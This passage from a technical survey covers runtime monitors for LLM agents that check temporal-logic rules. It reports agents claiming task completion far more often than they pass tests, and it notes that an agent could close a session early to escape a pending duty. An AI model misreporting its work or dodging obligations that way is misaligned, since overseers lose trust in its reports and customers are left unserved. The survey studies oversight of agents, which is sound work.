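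A company that wants to apply this to an LLM agent needs a usable model of the customer, the tools and the staff. With such a model, a monitor could warn as soon as an action leads outside the computed set of states. Options that expire are harder to express because the second condition also applies at the end of the run. For example, a right to cancel an order until it ships fails the definition once the agent has shipped the order.

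### Assumptions and guarantees

An agent can't send confirmations if the mail server is down. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues allow for such cases through their assumptions about the environment. A session satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G if it satisfies A → G. (G here stands for a formula, not for "always".)

Each atomic proposition belongs to either the agent or the environment. The agent's propositions cover its tool calls, their arguments and the counts derived from them. The environment's propositions cover tool results, user messages, granted permissions and other agents' actions. An assumption may use only the environment's propositions, so an author can't excuse the agent by assuming that it behaves well. A guarantee may use both kinds.

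An assumption also differs from a trigger. In G(refund → F confirm), the refund creates a duty during the run, whereas an assumption determines whether the contract binds the agent at all. An assumption can therefore excuse too much. If the company assumes that no mail error ever occurs and guarantees the confirmation rule, one mail error releases the agent from every confirmation in the session, including those it could have sent hours before the error. A verdict can also change in the agent's favor, from a failure by the agent to a broken assumption, if the agent exceeds its refund limit and the policy service later returns invalid data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that blame stays conditional until the end of the trace when an assumption depends on future observations.

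A narrower excuse can go into the guarantee itself:

G(refund → F(confirm ∨ mail_error))

An error now excuses a missing confirmation only for refunds that the agent had already paid when the error occurred.

Contracts can conflict, so the tool tests whether all assumptions and guarantees can hold together. If they can't, it lists the smallest conflicting sets. It skips sets whose assumptions exclude each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time.

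### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A session that consists of one lookup satisfies all three of the refund agent's rules, because it contains no refund that would need an approval, a confirmation or a log entry. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The verdict is correct, but it is weak evidence of good behavior. If an agent obeys the confirmation rule in 98 of 100 sessions, but 97 of the 100 contain no refund, it has obeyed the rule in only one of the three sessions with refunds.

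Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem with a rule requiring every file path, identifier and number in an agent's final answer to appear in some tool result. A refusal usually contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When they instructed models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals. A simple remedy is to monitor F refund alongside the confirmation rule and report sessions without a refund separately.

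Avoiding vacuous truth altogether can make a rule fail when nothing has gone wrong. In AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, Before(approve, refund) is false if either tool never appears. If this formula is used as the approval rule, the session with a single lookup breaks it. The rule must explicitly be made conditional on a refund, as in Called(refund) → Before(approve, refund).

### What counts as the next step?

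As the first section explained, a message to the customer between a refund and its log entry makes the entry late in ContrAgent's trace but not in AgentLTL's. The table adds two more systems, for an agent that calls the refund tool, receives the result, sends a two-sentence message and then calls the logging tool.

| System | One position for each | Positions from refund to log entry | Logging rule |
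|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | tool call together with its result | 1 | satisfied |
| ContrAgent | tool call or message by the agent | 2 | violated |
| TRAC, sentence by sentence | pair of an input and an output | 3 | violated |
| RAS-Eval | tool call, and again for its result | 2 | violated |

TRAC, the monitoring system of Alamdari and colleagues, lets the user decide how much counts as one output. If each sentence is an output, every sentence after the first comes with an empty input. This allows precise conversational rules, such as requiring a greeting before anything else, but rules that use X break easily because a slightly longer message moves the log entry to a later step. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes the choice explicit by having the user name the event that advances time. In its experiments, time advances just before each tool call. One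 of its rules requires that after control passes to a greeting agent, the next call is a greeting and the one after that returns control.

An author can make the logging rule independent of these choices by stating which events matter. Let "tool" be true at every position where a tool call starts. The formula

G(refund → Xˢ((¬tool) U log))

requires the next tool call after a refund to be a log entry, and skips messages and results. The session above satisfies it in all four systems.

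RAS-Eval also places an empty position before the first event, so the rule that an agent must begin with a greeting is written `X greet` there and `greet` elsewhere. It gives results their own positions, which makes it easy to distinguish a request for approval from an approval. AgentLTL and ContrAgent can do this too, with propositions about a call's result. A rule that checks only the name of the approval tool will accept a refund that a supervisor has refused.

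AgentLTL's built-in predicates describe the whole trace rather than the current position. Elkoussy and Perez define Called(refund) as true at every position if the agent calls the refund tool anywhere in the trace. Taken literally, G(Called(refund) → F Called(confirm)) therefore expresses only responded existence, and a confirmation sent before the refund satisfies it. To express the response rule, the rule's author can define a custom predicate that takes the position as an argument.

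### From policy text to formula

Language models can write these formulas, but they often get them wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong, with accuracy ranging from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The benchmark is small, and current models may do better than the ones tested, which date from 2025.

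Only two of the recorded errors were syntax errors, so a parser would have caught almost none of them. The most common faults were missing parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly formulated propositions (29) and formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement (23). Some formulas had several faults.

Permissions and exclusions caused the most trouble. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer was

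G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

where "override" means that the system permits a manual override. During EMCON, the left side is false, so the formula holds vacuously even if the system permits the override. The exception calls for a prohibition, such as G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override). Another requirement said that only the person who started a call may talk and that everyone else may only listen. Many translations covered just one of the two roles, and 27% were correct. By contrast, all the models always succeeded on a long requirement that the researchers had rated hard, probably because it spelled out a trigger, a response and the conditions for stopping.

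Translating into other languages can be harder. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A PDDL description covers more than a single rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Several methods restrict what the model can write. *LTLGuard* (2026) forces small models to follow the grammar of LTL and shows them similar solved examples. Together, these steps also tended to improve the meaning of the formulas. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with a classifier that chooses from fixed answers to a series of questions. Its choices determine the formula. On three benchmarks, the classifier was at least as accurate as the best language models that run locally, and used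 as little as a tenth of the time and energy.

The vocabulary can be fixed too. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that supplying the propositions in advance may improve accuracy, though it means more work for the developer. In the pipeline of Xiao and colleagues, a language model writes a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program then replaces the placeholders with predicates from a fixed list. The pipeline translates each formula back into English for a human to review. Their experiments use libraries that people had inspected, and they leave fully automatic translation to future work.

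Reviewing formulas one at a time won't reveal a missing rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates policies into Datalog, therefore includes a coverage check that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule. Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly over the tools' names and arguments, so domain experts have to write them. Alamdari and colleagues translated the rules by hand for two of their three test environments and compiled them automatically from existing PDDL for the third.

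Sample traces provide a further check, but a couple of them may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues list four example rules and test each on one violating and one compliant trace. One of the rules says that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula they give is equivalent to (¬send) W reconfirm, which doesn't mention reading. It passed both tests, but it forbids a harmless message before the agent has read anything, and it accepts the dangerous sequence "reconfirm, read, send". The sentence calls for

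G(read → ((¬send) W reconfirm))

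## How is a monitor built from a formula?

The verdict on a prefix depends on all its possible continuations, which a monitor can't check one by one. Rereading the whole session after every tool call would also be wasteful, so monitors usually keep a summary of the past with just enough information to evaluate any continuation. The summary can be the state of an automaton built in advance or a formula that the rest of the session must satisfy.

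### Compiling a rule into an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, and each event leads from the current state to exactly one next state. The DFA accepts a trace if the last event leads to an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

In De Giacomo and colleagues' construction, each state of the automaton is a set of formulas, all of which the remaining events must satisfy.

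1. The initial state contains only the rule itself.
2. For each state and each possible event, the algorithm works out what the requirements become after that event. Each minimal set of remaining requirements is a next state.
3. A state is accepting if all its formulas would hold with no further events. In that case formulas that begin with G count as true and those that begin with F count as false.
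4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until no new states or transitions appear.

An "or" in the rule can allow several next states after one event, so the resulting automaton may be nondeterministic. A standard method then converts it to a DFA by treating each set of states the automaton could be in as a single state.

For the confirmation rule, let R stand for G(refund → F confirm). The initial state is {R}. Lookups, approvals, log entries and confirmations leave it unchanged, while a refund leads to {R, F confirm}. From there, a confirmation leads back to {R}, and any other event, including another refund, changes nothing. If no more events occur, R is true and F confirm is false, so {R} is accepting and {R, F confirm} is not. The automaton has these two states and is already deterministic.

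The next task is to label each state with a verdict, which depends on the states that further events can reach:

| The state is | and can reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | some non-accepting state | currently satisfied |
| accepting | only accepting states | permanently satisfied |
| not accepting | some accepting state | currently violated |
| not accepting | only non-accepting states | permanently violated |

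(The condition for "currently violated" in De Giacomo and colleagues' paper contains a misprint that makes it impossible to meet, but their worked example agrees with this table.)

Each state of the confirmation rule's automaton can reach the other, so {R} means "currently satisfied" and {R, F confirm} means "currently violated". In the refund session, the automaton stays in {R} for the lookup and the approval, moves to {R, F confirm} at the refund, and stays there after the second lookup. The resulting verdicts match those from the earlier definitions.

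The other two rules need three states each, again with one kind of event per position:

| Rule | State | Accepting | Transitions to other states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | waiting | yes | approve → approved; refund → broken | currently satisfied |
| | approved | yes | none | permanently satisfied |
| | broken | no | none | permanently violated |
| Logging, strong next | clear | yes | refund → log due | currently satisfied |
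| | log due | no | log → clear; any other event → broken | currently violated |
| | broken | no | none | permanently violated |

With weak next, the logging rule has the same states and transitions, but "log due" is accepting and therefore means "currently satisfied".

Fabrizio Maggi, Marco Montali and others introduced this labeling in 2011 under the name "colored automata", with one color for each verdict. De Giacomo and colleagues later proved it correct. They showed that separate automata for the four verdicts would differ only in their accepting states, so a single automaton with four colors can replace them. Automata software often deletes states from which acceptance is impossible, but a monitor has to keep them because they mean "permanently violated".

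### Two automata for LTL3

For infinite traces, Bauer and colleagues start from Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on the trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Their construction has five steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for the rule and another for its negation.
2. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace from there.
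3. Make exactly the states that pass this check accepting, and treat both automata as automata for finite traces. The first now accepts every prefix that some continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. The second does the same for violating traces.
4. Make both deterministic and run them side by side. The verdict is "false" if the first rejects the prefix, "true" if the second rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept it.
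5. Merge states that no future event can distinguish.

An LTLf monitor needs only one automaton because swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a DFA gives the automaton for the negated rule. Swapping states doesn't work for nondeterministic automata, and some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent, so Bauer and colleagues negate the formula instead.

For the C++ rule ¬spawn U init, each Büchi automaton has two states. Their combination has four, which step 5 reduces to three, one for each verdict. For the confirmation rule, both automata accept every prefix, so step 5 leaves a single state with the verdict "inconclusive". The Büchi automaton for the rule tracks whether a confirmation is due, but the finished monitor does not, because this information never affects an LTL3 verdict.

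### Rewriting the rule after each event

The second method, called progression, comes from research on AI planning. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives a rule for each operator. In the table below, φ′ is the result of rewriting φ after the current event. The last row, for weak until, follows from the operator's definition.

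| Formula | After the event |
|---|---|
| p | true if p holds at this event, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ′ ∨ ψ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

An infinite trace satisfies the old formula exactly when the trace without its first event satisfies the new one. If the formula becomes "true" or "false", the monitor has a definite verdict.

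With R for the confirmation rule again, the refund session gives:

| Event | Rewritten formula | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 0: lookup | (false → F confirm) ∧ R | R |
| 1: approve | (false → F confirm) ∧ R | R |
| 2: refund | (true → F confirm) ∧ R | F confirm ∧ R |
| 3: lookup | F confirm ∧ (false → F confirm) ∧ R | F confirm ∧ R |

The two simplified formulas correspond to the two states of the automaton. Progression builds a state only when the session reaches it, while compilation builds all of them in advance.

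Progression can also handle finite traces if the monitor has a rule for evaluating the formula that remains when the trace ends. In *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues count G and W formulas as true at that point and F and U formulas as false. F confirm ∧ R is then false, so the verdict after the refund is again "currently violated".

The rule for X would turn both strong next (Xˢ log) and weak next (Xʷ log) into log, losing the difference between them. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this with a formula "end" that is true only if no events remain. Xˢ φ becomes φ ∧ ¬end, and Xʷ φ becomes φ ∨ end. Both versions of the logging rule then get the correct value if the session stops right after a refund.

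Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for TRAC, their monitor for LLM agents, mainly because it keeps the rules readable. A person can read F confirm ∧ R as "send a confirmation, and keep to the rule from now on". An automaton's state number means nothing without documentation. In *Computer Says No* (2020), Francalanza and Cini point out that a verdict alone doesn't show which part of a conjunction failed, or at which event an "always" rule broke. TRAC keeps a record of the event, the relevant facts and the new formula each time the formula changes. For the confirmation rule in the refund session, the record would have one entry, for the refund.

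An operator can also add or remove rules during a session without compiling anything, but the monitor checks a new rule only against events that occur after it is added. If the company adds the approval rule between the approval and the refund, the monitor will report a violation unless it first replays the earlier events.

A rule that has become "false" stays false, so basic TRAC can't count repeated violations. A variant resets the rule to its original form after each definite verdict. This works best with a separate formula for each rule. If the company combines the logging and confirmation rules into one formula, the missing log entry at position 3 makes the whole formula false, and the reset also deletes the pending F confirm.

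### Rules that conflict

Separate monitors can miss violations that arise only from rules in combination. Suppose the company forbids confirmations after the ticket is closed:

G(close → G ¬confirm)

This formula is a rule that the agent can break, whereas we treated a similar formula in an earlier section as a fact about the chat software.

If the agent closes the ticket after the second lookup, the session becomes lookup, approve, refund, lookup, close. The confirmation rule is currently violated, but a confirmation would still fulfill it. The closing rule is currently satisfied, since no confirmation has followed the close event. Neither monitor reports a permanent violation, but the agent can no longer obey both rules. It can either confirm the refund and break the closing rule, or leave the confirmation rule unfulfilled.

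An automaton for the conjunction detects this at the close event. Its states combine those of the two rules:

| Confirmation due? | Ticket closed? | Joint verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | currently satisfied |
| yes | no | currently violated |
| no | yes | currently satisfied |
| yes | yes | permanently violated |

A fifth state, for a confirmation sent after closing, is also permanently violated. No event leads from the state in the fourth row to an accepting state. This holds whether or not the session ends, so an LTL3 monitor for the conjunction would also report "false" at the close event, although an LTL3 monitor for the confirmation rule alone could never reach a verdict.

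De Giacomo and colleagues use the booking process described earlier to illustrate the problem. After "pay, accept regulations, cancel", the rules still require the customer to get a ticket but no longer allow it, and only a monitor for the whole set of rules detects this conflict immediately. They run this global monitor to check whether all the rules can still hold together, and a local monitor for each rule to track its status. A company can also write a rule in LDLf that determines which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

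A global monitor can be large because the numbers of states for each rule can multiply. Ten rules with two states each may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined states.

Progression avoids building all these states, but combining the rules into one formula isn't enough to detect the conflict. After the close event, the formula contains

F confirm ∧ G ¬confirm

which is a contradiction. A simplifier that knows only the laws of "and", "or" and "not" treats the two parts as unrelated, however. After another lookup, both parts are unchanged and the monitor still has no verdict. It reports the violation only if the agent sends a forbidden confirmation or the session ends.

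The same weakness affects single formulas. Amjad and colleagues give the example X a ∨ X ¬a, which is certain to be true before the first event. Simple progression reaches this verdict one event late, when the formula has become a ∨ ¬a. In other cases it never reaches the verdict. The formula G(lookup ∨ F false) is equivalent to G lookup, so an approval violates it, but the remaining formula then contains F false, which progression rewrites to itself at every later event.

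Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives every LTL3 verdict on time if the simplifier recognizes all formulas that are always true or always false. Recognizing them requires the kind of satisfiability check used to test a rulebook for contradictions, which can be slow, but the monitor repeats it only when the formula changes. Without full simplification, definite verdicts are still correct, but some arrive late or not at all.

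Alamdari and colleagues accept this limitation and cite Bauer and Falcone's view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That may be true of individual rules, but it seems less safe to assume for a company's whole rulebook, since different people may write rules that are sensible separately but conflict in some sessions.

### How large do monitors get?

In the worst case, the number of states in the smallest DFA for an LTLf formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. For scale, 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. One exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. LTL3 monitors have the same worst case.

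A monitor can avoid the second exponential blow-up by keeping the nondeterministic automaton and tracking the set of states it could be in. Bauer and colleagues' implementation does this, which takes more work per event.

In practice, their monitors were small. They obtained useful monitors for 54 formulas from the Dwyer collection, and the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula. Every monitor had fewer states than the two Büchi automata it came from, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Doubly exponential growth therefore seems unlikely to be a problem for a company with ordinary permissions and duties, at least if each rule has its own monitor. The measurements don't cover a whole rulebook joined into one formula.

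With progression, the formula can grow as the session continues. Each unconfirmed refund adds another copy of F confirm unless the monitor removes duplicates. Barringer and colleagues prevent unlimited growth by rewriting each formula into a standard form in which duplicates cancel. If the original rule has length n, the formula needs space of order n · 2ⁿ and each event takes time of order n² · 2²ⁿ, however long the session lasts. Both bounds are singly exponential because the monitor stores only its current formula, not every formula it might reach.

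Barringer and colleagues used their tool, EAGLE, to test a planetary rover's controller, a program of 35,000 lines. The first run revealed a previously unknown error in which one task did not detect that another had ended too early. Amjad and colleagues note that simplification has kept formulas manageable in most practical uses, although some can still grow exponentially.

### Checking the trace directly

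For many rules, the monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the events so far, without an automaton or rewriting. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this is possible. The evaluation takes time proportional to the trace's length times the formula's, as it does for a completed trace, and so avoids the doubly exponential blow-up.

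Ordinary LTLf evaluation can't always replace a monitor, because it doesn't distinguish verdicts that later events could change from permanent ones. Brunello and colleagues therefore use a stricter evaluation, in which a formula counts as established only if the observed events make it true whatever follows. G φ is never established, since a later event could violate it, and weak next is not automatically true at the end of the trace. To detect a violation of a safety rule, the monitor checks whether the observed events establish the rule's negation.

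This finds every violation on time if the rule is "intentionally safe", a term Kupferman and Vardi introduced in 2001. It means every bad prefix contains all the evidence of the violation, so the monitor can detect it without considering future events. G(lookup ∨ F false) isn't intentionally safe, because the events never establish its negation, F(¬lookup ∧ G true). The matching notion for guarantee properties is "intentionally cosafe".

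Brunello and colleagues prove that on finite traces, every formula Gα in which α refers only to the present and past is intentionally safe. This covers every safety rule in LTLf, provided the rule is in the past-time form described earlier. Likewise, every formula Fα with such an α is intentionally cosafe.

There are exceptions on infinite traces. F(Y p), "at some point, p held one event earlier", becomes certain as soon as p holds, because another event must follow, but the observed events establish it only when that event arrives. Brunello and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies such exceptions in polynomial space. The previous upper bound, for LTL formulas in general, was exponential space.

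The method is less useful when a rule's past-time form is long. Artale and colleagues showed in 2023 that some LTLf formulas are exponentially shorter than any equivalent that uses only past operators. The method does not apply to the confirmation rule because that rule is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. Ordinary LTLf evaluation is enough for that rule because its verdicts are never permanent.

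Repeating the full evaluation after every event would also be wasteful, because the monitor would evaluate about half a million positions in a session of 1,000 events. For past-time rules, the monitor can instead store the latest value of each part of the formula, as EAGLE does. The approval rule then needs a single bit, which the monitor sets at the first approval and checks at each refund.

### Rules about data and time

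The approval rule has so far treated all approvals alike. If a supervisor approves refund 17 and the agent pays refund 18, the agent obeys the rule as written. The company probably wants an approval for the same refund:

G ∀r (refund(r) → O approve(r))

Here r ranges over refund numbers. If there are only a few possible numbers, the author can write a separate rule for each, but a company usually can't list them in advance.

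EAGLE uses parameters to handle data. In Barringer and colleagues' example, whenever a variable x has a positive value k, another variable y must later equal k, so EAGLE stores k in the new obligation. Similarly, paying refund 18 could create the obligation F confirm(18), which confirming refund 17 would not remove. The monitor's memory then grows with the number of unconfirmed refunds, because obligations with different refund numbers can't be merged.

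EAGLE treats time as another kind of data. If the agent pays a refund at 14:00 and must confirm it within an hour, EAGLE adds the limit to the current time and stores 15:00 as the deadline. If no confirmation has arrived by then, the obligation becomes false at the first event after 15:00. If the agent does nothing after the refund, the monitor needs a clock event to detect that the deadline has passed.

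Metric first-order temporal logic combines quantifiers over data with time limits on the temporal operators. For example,

G ∀r (refund(r) → O[0, 24h] approve(r))

requires an approval for the same refund within the preceding 24 hours. MonPoly, a tool from David Basin's group at ETH Zurich that researchers have also applied to logs of AI agents, monitors a large part of this logic. In outline, it keeps a table for each temporal part of the rule. For the formula above, the table holds the numbers and times of approvals, and MonPoly can delete an entry after 24 hours. When a refund arrives, the tool looks up its number and reports that number if there is no valid approval.

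MonPoly requires every future operator to have a time limit, so that it can eventually decide whether the rule holds at each position. It accepts "confirm each refund within 24 hours" but not "confirm each refund eventually". MonPoly must also be able to list the violations. It can list refunds without an approval, but not all numbers without an approval, because there are infinitely many.

Conflicts between rules are harder to detect when the rules refer to data. No program can decide for every first-order formula whether it is satisfiable, so no monitor can always report a joint violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. A company can still use automata to look for conflicts in the order of events, and use a tool such as MonPoly to match refund numbers and deadlines.

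## What happens to duties still pending when the session ends?

After the second lookup, the confirmation rule is currently violated. If the customer then closes the chat and the agent can do nothing more, the rule can no longer be satisfied, so the violation is final.

Xiao and colleagues define the value of a contract in ContrAgent separately for open and ended sessions:

| Value | While the session lasts | Once it has ended |
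|---|---|---|
| idle | the assumption is permanently violated | the trace violates the assumption |
| fail | the guarantee is permanently violated, but the assumption is not | the trace satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee |
| active | neither is permanently violated | the trace satisfies both |

"Active" changes its meaning at the end. During the session, it covers both "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", so it doesn't show whether a customer is still waiting. After the session, it means that the agent has kept its side of the contract. If the assumption is simply "true", the refund agent's rules have these values:

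| Guarantee | After the refund | After the second lookup | Once the session has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | active | active | active |
| Confirmation | active | active | fail |
| Logging | active | fail | fail |

The end of a session can also excuse the agent. Suppose the contract assumes that the payment provider eventually sends a receipt (F receipt). While the session is open, a missing receipt leaves the contract active. If the session ends without a receipt, the contract becomes idle, even though the customer never got a confirmation. An agent that can close the session itself could escape its duty by closing it before the receipt arrives.

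### When is a session over?

The end valuation is correct only if the trace is complete, and sessions stop for different reasons.

When an agent declares itself finished, that is good evidence that it will make no more calls, but poor evidence that it has fulfilled its duties. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, ran seven models on 87 tasks that involved using tools and producing files. The share of runs in which the agent claimed completion exceeded the share that passed the official tests by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points, depending on the model. A monitor can treat the trace as complete if the software stops the agent after such a declaration, but not if the customer can reply and the same agent continues, because then only a turn has ended.

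An agent may also run out of tool calls. In their tests of AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez allow 10d + 10 calls on a task of difficulty d. After the last call, the trace is complete and a missing confirmation is a real violation, even if the agent might have sent it with one more call. Because the limit is known beforehand, the monitor can ignore longer continuations. With a limit of four events, the confirmation rule is already permanently violated at the second lookup, but with a limit of five the agent can still comply if its last event is the confirmation.

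The monitoring software can also end a run early. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's settings, it terminates the run after three violations of the same constraint. They warn that stopping in the middle of a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the software stops the refund agent between the refund and the confirmation because the agent broke another rule, the stop causes a second violation.

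After a crash, the trace may lack past events as well as future ones. Suppose the program fails just after asking the mail server to send the confirmation and before recording a result. The trace is the same whether or not the customer received the email, so no formula over recorded events can distinguish the two cases. *ADF-EA* (2026) describes a system that supervises the execution of agents' actions and marks each attempt as settled, in flight or unknown. The system also keeps a list of unresolved obligations, and the agent can't remove one by omitting it from a new plan.

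Treating the trace as complete is not justified here until someone checks with the mail server. LTLf has no verdict for such a case, but service-level agreements do. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) adopt that verdict for agents that use online services in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. Their verifier returns "not determined" when it lacks enough readable evidence to decide whether a task succeeded.

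If the customer leaves, whether the trace is complete depends on what the agent can still do. A confirmation that has to appear in the chat can't reach a customer who has closed it, so the trace is complete for that rule. If an email is enough, the agent can still send one, and the company has no reason to end the trace when the customer leaves. If the customer stops typing but keeps the chat open, the company needs a timeout. The verdict at the timeout is final only by convention, because the customer may come back.

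A session that will resume later, or that another agent takes over, is not complete. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes that a session count as fulfilled only if there is accepted evidence of the outcome and all obligations have been discharged or validly transferred. Failed, cancelled or disputed sessions may still end, but they do not count as fulfilled. A company should therefore record whether a session has ended separately from whether any duties were still pending.

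A handover needs particular care in ContrAgent, which assigns other agents' actions to the environment. A confirmation by the second agent doesn't automatically count as one by the first. The company can monitor both agents on one joint trace, or let an accepted handover discharge the first agent's duty:

G(refund → F(confirm ∨ accepted))

The second agent then needs its own rule that starts with the duty already pending. If the record has a gap between the two parts of a session, neither LTLf nor the usual prefix verdicts apply directly. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) explores semantics for traces with such gaps.

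### Three views of a run cut off from outside

Eisner and colleagues distinguish three ways to evaluate a formula on a truncated trace. Under the weak view, a formula holds if nothing in the trace has violated it yet. Under the strong view, it holds only if the trace already contains everything needed to establish it. The neutral view is the ordinary LTLf evaluation.

In the weak view, the empty trace beyond the cut satisfies every formula, even "false", while in the strong view it satisfies none, not even "true". X and U then keep the same conditions as on infinite traces, but these conditions may refer to positions beyond the cut. Negation switches between the views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly.

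For the unconfirmed refund, F confirm holds weakly because the weak view counts a position beyond the cut as a confirmation, so the whole confirmation rule also holds weakly. The rule fails strongly because G also requires the inner formula to hold beyond the cut, where nothing holds strongly. The same reasoning applies to any finite trace, so F φ is always true in the weak view and G φ is always false in the strong view.

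| Rule | Events before the cut | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | lookup | true | true | false |
| Approval | lookup, approve, refund, lookup | true | true | true |
| Approval | lookup, refund | false | false | false |
| Confirmation | lookup, approve, refund, lookup | true | false | false |
| Confirmation | lookup, approve, refund, lookup, confirm | true | true | false |

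A rule that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. In the strong view W acts like U, so the approval rule in the first row fails until an approval arrives. In the weak view U acts like W. Strong and weak next also have the same meaning within each of these two views, so if the session ends right after a refund, a logging rule holds weakly and fails strongly, whichever next operator it uses.

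A company investigating an outage can use the weak view to check whether the agent had already broken a rule. Under this view, an unapproved refund before the outage is still a violation, but a missing confirmation is not. The neutral view shows which sessions contain a refund that still needs a confirmation. The strong view is useful for the approval rule, where a pass means that nothing after the cut could have broken the rule. It is not useful for the confirmation rule, which always fails under the strong view, even if the agent has confirmed every refund.

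A weak "true" also gives limited reassurance, because a rule and its negation can both hold weakly, as the confirmation rule and its negation do on the four-event session. A rule can also hold weakly when no continuation could satisfy it. When the agent closes the ticket with a confirmation still due, the confirmation rule and the earlier ban on confirmations after closing can no longer both be satisfied, but their conjunction still holds weakly.

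Eisner and colleagues also provide an operator, trunc_w, that writes a cut into the rule itself. The formula φ trunc_w b holds on an ended trace if φ holds, or if b is true at some position and the events before it satisfy φ weakly. With R for the confirmation rule, the company could write

R trunc_w outage

The session "lookup, approve, refund, outage" satisfies this formula because the outage cancels the open duty. The session "lookup, refund, outage" would still violate the approval rule if the same operator were applied to it, because the events before the outage already break that rule. If a rule held weakly before the outage, events after the outage cannot violate it, so the monitor needs to start a fresh copy of the rule if the agent resumes work.

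### Ways to handle an open duty

The simplest policy is to wait until the session ends before judging pending duties. AgentLTL leaves rules such as "eventually confirm" to its offline score, which is one minus the violated constraints' share of the total weight. A forgotten confirmation therefore lowers the score in proportion to the rule's weight. Waiting doesn't interrupt the agent and can't block a legitimate action, but by the time the monitor finds the violation, the customer has already left without a confirmation. The policy therefore suits evaluation and training better than a live service, unless someone follows up the violations afterwards.

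ContrAgent adds reminders. When the trigger in a rule of the form G(trigger → X tool) occurs, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make the required call and rejects any other action the agent proposes next. For rules with F, it lists every duty still pending at the end of the session and prompts the agent to perform it. The contract fails only if the agent still does not do so.

A reminder adds a message and possibly another model call, and the agent may ignore it. The final reminder also works only if the agent can still act, so it doesn't help after a crash or an exhausted budget. The stricter policy for next-step duties can leave the agent stuck. If the logging tool is broken, an agent that has just paid a refund can't log it or do anything else, and the customer's other requests have to wait.

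A stronger policy is to block the agent from finishing while a duty is open. SpecHarness, built by Li and colleagues, extracts obligations from the instructions visible to the agent and accepts a request to finish only when it has valid, up-to-date evidence for every mandatory one. Averaged over their seven models, the proportion of runs that passed the official tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the proportion that the system accepted but that failed those tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. These figures cover the whole system, which also gives the agent feedback and chances to make repairs, so the refusals alone don't account for the gains.

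Many of these obligations concern the state of a file rather than an event, so they can become pending again after they are met. Once a confirmation is in the trace, F confirm stays true, but a file that passed a check may fail it after the next edit. SpecHarness therefore marks evidence as stale when something the evidence depends on changes. When Li and colleagues switched this feature off and made 248 targeted changes, the system would have accepted outdated evidence in every case.

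Refusing completion too readily can also make runs fail that would otherwise pass. SpecHarness normally lets an obligation block completion only if its check has proved reliable during development. When this restriction was removed, one model's rate of wrongly accepted runs fell from 6.9% to 5.7%, but the share of runs passing without SpecHarness that still passed with it also fell, from 96.8% to 90.3%.

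Some duties can't be fulfilled however long the session stays open, so a monitor that refuses to end the session needs a limit. Orzechowski and colleagues tested agents that had to copy a file to another site or delete it everywhere. Each task had a 30-second deadline, and a separate program checked the service every three seconds. When nothing enforced the check, 23 of 56 copying runs missed the deadline even without an injected fault. With enforcement, the system didn't mark an unverified task as complete. Instead, it waited, called the agent again, or did both, depending on the apparent cause. It allowed at most three such cycles and 120 seconds in total, checking the time between cycles, before ending the task as "terminated unverified". A monitor that keeps the refund session open because the mail server is down needs a similar way to end it, preferably one that alerts a person. The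 monitor can also only keep the agent from ending the session, so a customer can still leave.

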